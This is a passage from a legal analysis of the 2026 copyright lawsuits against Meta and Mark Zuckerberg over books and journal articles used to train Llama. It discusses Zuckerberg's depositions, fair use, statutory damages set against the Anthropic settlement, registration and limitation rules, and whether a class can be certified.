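Zuckerberg testified for four and a half hours in December 2024. He answered "No" when asked whether he had heard of LibGen, according to Meta's *Administrative Motion to Quash Apex Deposition* (2026). Meta says he also denied knowing that employees had torrented training data or removed copyright management information.

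This testimony could be consistent with the April 2023 message. Zuckerberg could have approved a general plan to use unlicensed books without learning the name of the library or how employees would download from it. That would weaken Count V in particular, because it is hard to induce torrenting without knowing about it. But a jury might doubt that he was asked in such vague terms.

In August 2026, Meta moved to prevent a second deposition of Zuckerberg in four related cases, brought by Entrepreneur Media, Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cognella, and Cambronne and others. Only Meta is a defendant in those cases. It relied on the apex doctrine, which protects senior executives from testifying unless they have unique firsthand knowledge and the other side has tried less intrusive sources. Meta argued that other employees knew more about licensing, training data and Llama's output. If Zuckerberg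 had to testify, Meta wanted a two-hour limit and few questions about events before his first deposition.

Chhabria denied the motion on August 11, according to Mealey's *Judge Says Mark Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Cases* (2026). He adopted the plaintiffs' arguments, including the claim that Zuckerberg had firsthand knowledge of Meta's decisions about AI, as Law360 reported. The deadline for the deposition was August 26, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Mark Zuckerberg will be deposed again* (2026). It is unclear whether it took place by then. The order does not cover the publishers' case, but Meta would have trouble using the apex doctrine there because Zuckerberg is a defendant.

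The Hobbs authors have dropped their claims against two other people, Guillaume Lample, who had worked on some of the Llama models, and Joelle Pineau, who had overseen the development of Llama 1. The judge approved the dismissals on September 11, according to PayAuthors' *Two individual defendants, Guillaume Lample and Joelle Pineau, are dismissed without prejudice* (2026). The authors chose to drop these claims and can sue both people again, so the dismissals are weak evidence of whether executives can be liable. They kept Zuckerberg as a defendant in the complaint they filed five days later.

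### How the claims depend on Meta's defense

Zuckerberg does not need a separate fair-use defense. If Meta's copying was fair, he authorized something lawful, and the direct and contributory claims against him both fail. If Meta's defense fails for only some of its conduct, the result depends on which part:

| Conduct that is not fair use | CMI claim against Meta | Claims against Zuckerberg |
|---|---|---|
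| Training | Can go forward | Count III only |
| Downloads from shadow libraries | Weak | Count I, with Count V as a fallback |
| Uploads while torrenting | Fails under Chhabria's reasoning in Kadrey | Count IV, with Count V as a fallback |

Count V covers only torrenting, so the publishers must prove that Zuckerberg was a direct infringer to hold him liable for training or for the web scrapes in Count II. Their evidence about his role in the scrapes is especially thin.

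Even if Meta loses on fair use, Zuckerberg can still win by disputing his own part in the decisions. Meta's fair-use defense looks weakest on uploading, but his denial may help him most there, since a person can approve the use of a dataset without knowing that downloading it will also upload parts of it to other people.

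## Statutory damages and the size of the class

The publishers have not said how much money they want. They ask for statutory damages "up to the maximum provided by law". These damages fall within a legal range for each work and require no proof of actual loss. If Meta's fair-use defense failed, the total would depend mainly on how many works qualified and how much a jury awarded for each.

### The relief and the proposed class

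Until the final judgment, the publishers can choose to claim their actual losses plus Meta's profits from the infringement instead of statutory damages. That would be risky because a court might value the loss on a textbook at its retail price or a modest license fee, and the publishers would have to connect Meta's profits to the copying, although Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. They also want attorneys' fees, interest and separate damages for the deleted copyright notices.

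The proposed class consists of everyone who owns the copyright, or part of it, in a work that meets all of these conditions:

- The work is a book with an ISBN, or a journal article with a DOI or ISSN. These are standard identification numbers.
- Meta copied it without permission by torrenting, from a web scrape or while developing a Llama model, or distributed it while torrenting.
- The owner registered it with the US Copyright Office within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Meta copied or distributed it.

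The class period starts no later than October 1, 2022. The class includes beneficial owners, such as authors who transferred their copyright to a publisher in return for royalties.

The publishers accuse Meta of copying "millions of copyrighted works" (Fortune, 2026). For the class, they claim only that Meta infringed "many thousands of copyrights" belonging to its members. Both statements could be true, because the class conditions exclude a large share of the works in a shadow library.

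### How a jury would set the award

Section 504(c) of the Copyright Act sets ordinary statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work. If the infringement was willful, the maximum rises to $150,000. A court can award as little as $200 if the infringer had no reason to know it was infringing, but this reduction is usually unavailable when the published copy carried a copyright notice, as most books do.

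Either side can demand that a jury set the amount, and juries are unpredictable. In a case over 440 television episodes, a judge ordered the station owner C. Elvin Feltner to pay Columbia Pictures $8.8 million. Feltner persuaded the Supreme Court in 1998 that he had a right to a jury, and a jury then awarded Columbia $31.68 million.

A copyright owner can recover only one statutory award per work, however many times the defendant copied it. If Meta downloaded Stewart's calculus textbook, uploaded pieces of it and trained four models on it, Cengage would receive a single award for the book. Suing Zuckerberg doesn't add a second award if he and Meta are jointly liable.

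This rule keeps the total down, but it makes a partial victory less valuable to Meta. Suppose Chhabria decided that training on the textbook was fair use but downloading it was not. The range of statutory damages for the book would be the same as if Meta had lost on both, though a jury might choose a lower figure. Anthropic was in roughly this position when it settled.

Infringement is willful if the defendant knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the risk. As Chhabria noted in Kadrey, a reasonable belief in fair use prevents a finding of willfulness in the Ninth Circuit. The belief must also be sincere. In Evergreen Safety Council v. RSA Network (2012), the Ninth Circuit explained that a defendant whose belief is reasonable and sincere does not become a willful infringer just by continuing after the owner complains.

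Meta has a good argument that any infringement in training was not willful, since a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, agreed that the training was fair use. But he ruled after most of the alleged copying, so his decision is better evidence that it was reasonable to believe this than that Meta believed it at the time. Meta's position is weaker on uploading, because some employees warned that it might be illegal. If a jury found that Meta had willfully infringed copyright by uploading a particular book, it could award up to $150,000 for that book, even if Meta had sincerely and reasonably believed that the training was fair. The jury could also award as little as $750, because willfulness raises the maximum but not the minimum.

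For Count VI, section 1203 sets separate damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each CMI violation. The minimum is more than three times the minimum for infringement, so this seemingly secondary claim could add a lot to the total. The publishers count every removal, and every later use of a work without its notice, as a separate violation. A court might instead count one violation per book, or treat one run of a script as a single violation.

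### The Bartz settlement

The obvious benchmark is Anthropic's settlement with authors and publishers. Its terms appear in the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California signed on July 20, 2026. She took over the case after Alsup.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for 482,460 books that it had downloaded from LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror, another shadow library. That is about $3,100 per book before fees and expenses, roughly four times the $750 minimum, which the order describes as the most common award in copyright cases. Anthropic also agreed to destroy its pirated files. In return, the owners gave up their claims over its past copying but kept any claims over Claude's output or Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025, onward.

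The eligibility rules in the Anthropic case were much like the ones the publishers propose. The owner had to register the book within three months of publication, or within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded it. Courts presume that the facts in a registration made within five years are correct, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove them for every book.

The Bartz class did not include journal articles but did include books that had only an ASIN, Amazon's product number. The publishers' definition requires an ISBN, so it would exclude some self-published e-books that qualified in Bartz.

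By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the books eligible for the Anthropic settlement. Some estimates put average participation in class settlements below 10%, according to the *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) from Writer Beware, a blog that warns authors about publishing scams. Anthropic gets no money back for unclaimed books, so a lower claims rate would have meant larger payments to the owners who filed.

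The class lawyers first asked for $300 million in fees and later reduced that to $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million. Two law firms that received none of it are appealing to the Ninth Circuit, as Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ* reports.

The first installment went out in the week of November 23 and was $2,203.56 per book, about 70% of the total, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins*. Owners will receive the rest after Anthropic pays the last $450 million into the fund, which is due by September 25, 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026*. The administrator is holding back payments for books whose owners still disagree about how to divide the money, according to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement.

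Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, reported for NPR that some authors considered $3,100 small compensation for the threat they face from AI. Others objected in court that it was far below the $150,000 maximum. Martínez-Olguín replied that they could have lost at trial and received nothing. Citing an earlier case, she added that even if they had won billions, an appeals court might have found the sum unconstitutional.

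Meta would probably resist paying the same rate as Anthropic. When Anthropic settled, Judge Alsup had already certified a class and refused to rule that its library of pirated books was fair use. Meta has won a ruling that its downloads of the Kadrey plaintiffs' books were fair use, and no court has certified a class against it. But Meta is much richer than Anthropic, and the publishers are suing it for uploading books and removing copyright notices as well as for downloading.

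### What different numbers of works would cost

The table below is arithmetic, not a forecast. It multiplies a number of eligible works by an amount for each.

| Amount per work | 100,000 works | 500,000 works | 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum ($750) | $75 million | $375 million | $750 million |
| Bartz rate ($3,100) | $310 million | $1.55 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Ordinary maximum ($30,000) | $3 billion | $15 billion | $30 billion |
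| Willful maximum ($150,000) | $15 billion | $75 billion | $150 billion |
| Added for CMI, minimum ($2,500) | $250 million | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Added for CMI, maximum ($25,000) | $2.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $25 billion |

The CMI rows assume one violation per work, and Meta would owe those amounts only if it also lost on Count VI.

For books alone, the middle column is a reasonable starting point. Meta has admitted using LibGen and Z-Library, and the Bartz list of 482,460 books came from similar collections. Journal articles are harder to estimate. Sci-Hub holds tens of millions of papers, so even a small share of them could push the total past a million works.

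Meta reported revenue of about $201 billion and a profit of about $60 billion for 2025. Paying for 500,000 works would cost it less than three days' revenue at the Bartz rate, a quarter of its annual profit at the ordinary maximum, and more than its entire annual profit at the willful maximum. Meta could easily afford a settlement like Anthropic's, so it is probably fighting more because of later lawsuits and the cost of future training data.

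*Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed by a group of textbook authors in a separate suit against Meta, says that the company acknowledged in securities filings that it could face litigation over training on copyrighted material. Companies routinely list such risks, and the disclosure does not indicate how much Meta expects to pay. Money set aside for the case would be more informative, because US accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable and can be reasonably estimated.

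A court would be unlikely to let the largest figures in the table stand. In Wakefield v. ViSalus (2022), a jury found that a marketing company had made about 1.85 million illegal robocalls. At the legal minimum of $500 per call, it owed $925 million. The Ninth Circuit told the trial judge to reconsider whether that total was so disproportionate that it violated due process, even though each $500 award was lawful. Meta could make the same argument, but only against an extreme total. It would not help much against an award near the Bartz rate.

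### Registration before infringement

Several rules could reduce the number of eligible works, but Meta has not yet raised any of them against the publishers. In its answer to Entrepreneur Media, it pleaded missing registrations, lack of ownership, the three-year time limit and excessive damages. It could also argue that a journal issue is a single work, that earlier preprints undermine a registration, or that Kadrey did not pause that time limit for later class actions, but it does not appear to have done so in any Llama case.

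The most important limit is probably section 412. It denies statutory damages and attorneys' fees if the infringement began before the owner registered the work, unless the owner registered within three months of publication. The publishers' class definition already excludes works that don't meet this registration requirement.

Bartz shows how much difference the conditions can make. The authors there accused Anthropic of downloading more than seven million books, according to Faisal, but the final list contained only about 7% of that number. The reasons included late or missing registrations, duplicate files, and books without the right identifiers.

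An owner who registered late may not get statutory damages even for copying that happened after registration. In Derek Andrew v. Poof Apparel (2008), the Ninth Circuit treated a series of similar infringements as one continuing infringement that started with the first. Suppose a small press published a book in 2020, Meta copied it in 2022, and the press registered it in 2024. The press would probably get no statutory damages even if Meta copied the book again for Llama 4. The press could argue that uploading is a different kind of infringement, but it would need evidence that Meta first uploaded the book after the registration.

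### Journal issues and preprints

Section 504(c) could limit Elsevier's statutory damages in a way that mostly does not affect the other publishers. It provides that "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work", and a journal issue is a compilation of articles. For an issue containing 20 articles, the ordinary maximum is $30,000 if the issue counts as one work and $600,000 if each article counts separately.

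Appeals courts disagree about how to apply this rule. In Bryant v. Media Right Productions (2010), the Second Circuit allowed one award per music album, because the owners had issued the songs as albums. It refused to consider whether each song had economic value of its own. The Ninth Circuit does consider this, though it doesn't treat the answer as decisive. In VHT v. Zillow (2023), it upheld separate awards for about 2,700 real estate photographs, even though their owner had registered them in groups as part of a database.

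Elsevier sells individual articles online, which is good evidence that each has independent value. The transfer to California therefore probably helps the publishers on statutory damages, although it hurt them on market harm.

Authors Alliance raises a different objection to journal registrations. Copyright Office rules let a publisher register several issues of a periodical together, but the registration covers an individual article only if the article first appeared in one of those issues and the claimant fully owned it when applying. Many researchers post a preprint on a site such as bioRxiv or SSRN months before the journal publishes the final version. If the preprint counts as first publication, the registration may not cover the article.

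This could exclude many articles, but courts have not settled whether posting a paper online counts as publication under the Copyright Act. Elsevier could also argue that the final article contains new material, added in peer review and editing, that first appeared in the journal. It would have more trouble with open-access articles whose authors kept the copyright, because it may not fully own them.

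Copyright protects an article even if it is unregistered. Its owner could register it now and sue for actual damages, but those might be little more than the price of a download.

### The three-year limit and later class actions

The three-year limit mainly threatens the claims over Books3, which Meta had named as a source more than three years before the publishers sued.

The Kadrey plaintiffs filed their proposed class action on July 7, 2023. Under American Pipe v. Utah (1974), a proposed class action pauses the time limit for the individual claims of the people it would include. But in China Agritech v. Resh (2018), the Supreme Court held that it does not pause the limit for a new class action. If Kadrey's proposed class covered Cengage, for example, Cengage might still be able to sue on its own over Books3, but the rest of the publishers' class could not rely on Kadrey to bring a late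 class action.

The textbook authors seem to have planned around this problem. They sued on July 2, 2026, five days before the third anniversary of the Kadrey filing, and argue that nobody could have discovered Meta's copying before that filing. They also say Meta concealed its torrenting until its internal records became public in January 2025. The second argument is stronger, because Meta's disclosure of Books3 undercuts the first.

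Even if Meta won on Books3, the number of awards might not fall much. The Supreme Court explained in Petrella v. MGM (2014) that each new act of copying starts a new three-year period to sue, and the publishers allege that Meta copied their works again for later models. One timely infringement of a work is enough for an award. The time limit would matter more if Chhabria found the training fair and only the earliest downloads unlawful. In Warner Chappell v. Nealy (2024), the Supreme Court held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages for infringement more than three years old.

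### The textbook authors' challenge

Each work is eligible for only one award of statutory damages, so its author and publisher have to share it. Kenneth Saladin, who writes anatomy textbooks for McGraw Hill, tried to join the publishers' case on May 29, 2026, to protect textbook authors' separate interests. The New York court quickly refused but said he could ask again when it considered class certification, according to Authors Alliance.

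Saladin and several other authors sued Meta and Zuckerberg in California instead. Pawlak (2026) notes in *Textbook Authors File Lawsuit Against Meta* that the lead plaintiffs include the treasurer and a past president of the Textbook and Academic Authors Association. All five publishers suing Meta except Hachette publish books by these authors, either directly or through subsidiaries.

The authors want to represent everyone who wrote a textbook that Meta copied and owns rights in it, subject to much the same registration rules. Most members of this class would also belong to the publishers' class as beneficial owners. The authors' *Class Action Complaint* estimates that textbooks make up about a quarter of the works Meta copied, but it does not explain the basis for that figure.

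Their distrust comes partly from Bartz. There, authors and publishers split the money equally by default, except for educational books, whose owners had to follow their contracts. When he tried to join the publishers' case, Saladin alleged that a major educational publisher had told its authors by email during the Bartz process that in many cases they should claim only their royalty rate, such as 10%.

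If 125,000 of 500,000 eligible works were textbooks, they would bring about $388 million at the Bartz rate. Their authors would receive about $39 million under a 10% royalty and $194 million under an equal split. A publisher can argue that both sides agreed to divide income from the book according to the royalty. An author can reply that damages for piracy are not sales and that few contracts anticipated them.

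The textbook authors have asked Chhabria to appoint their lawyers to represent textbook authors while the case is pending. The publishers called this premature and unnecessary (PayAuthors, *Publishers suing Meta oppose textbook authors' bid*, 2026). The Kadrey authors also objected, saying nobody had shown a conflict of interest (PayAuthors, *Kadrey authors also oppose textbook authors' bid*, 2026). Chhabria refused to postpone the hearing (PayAuthors, *Judge Chhabria refuses to push back briefing on textbook authors' bid*, 2026), but it is unclear how he ruled on the request.

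Later in October, the textbook authors' association complained to the Bartz judge that the process for resolving payment disputes was confusing, buggy and biased toward publishers, according to PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026). The authors can cite the letter as a concrete example, although it concerns a different case and comes from a group that was not a party to it.

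### Whether Chhabria will certify a class

To certify a class for damages, Chhabria must find that common questions outweigh individual ones, that a class action is the best way to handle the claims, and that the named plaintiffs will fairly represent everyone else.

Authors Alliance doubts that the publishers can meet these requirements. Someone would have to check each article's publication history, registration and ownership, and contracts rarely address AI training. Some articles carry Creative Commons licenses, which let the public reuse them under certain conditions. The group calculates that spending 30 minutes on each of 440,000 works would take 220,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work for one person. It also points out that copyright owners disagree about whether AI training is lawful.

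The publishers answer that Meta infringed everyone's works in the same ways, that its records will identify the owners, and that their own interests do not conflict with other class members' interests. Bartz partly supports the publishers, since Alsup certified a class of book owners, most of whom came forward. But Anthropic asked the Ninth Circuit to review that certification and settled while the request was pending, so no appeals court has approved the approach. Journal articles would also be harder to sort than books.

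Market dilution, the publishers' best argument against fair use, may also make it harder to certify a class, because dilution varies with the type of work. Evidence that AI-written romances hurt human novelists would not show harm to the market for a paper on liver cancer. Chhabria could certify smaller classes, such as one for textbooks or one for genre fiction, or a class limited to the downloads. The uploading claim does not depend on dilution, but it too may require separate proof for each book, in this case that Meta sent out pieces of it.

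Without a class, the publishers could still sue over their own works. The maximum for willful infringement of the 27 sample works alone is $4.05 million, a negligible sum for Meta. The publishers would presumably add the rest of their catalogs, which could bring the total back into the billions. Other owners would have to bring their own suits, as more than 200 authors already have, and many would probably decide that an award of a few thousand dollars was not worth the cost.
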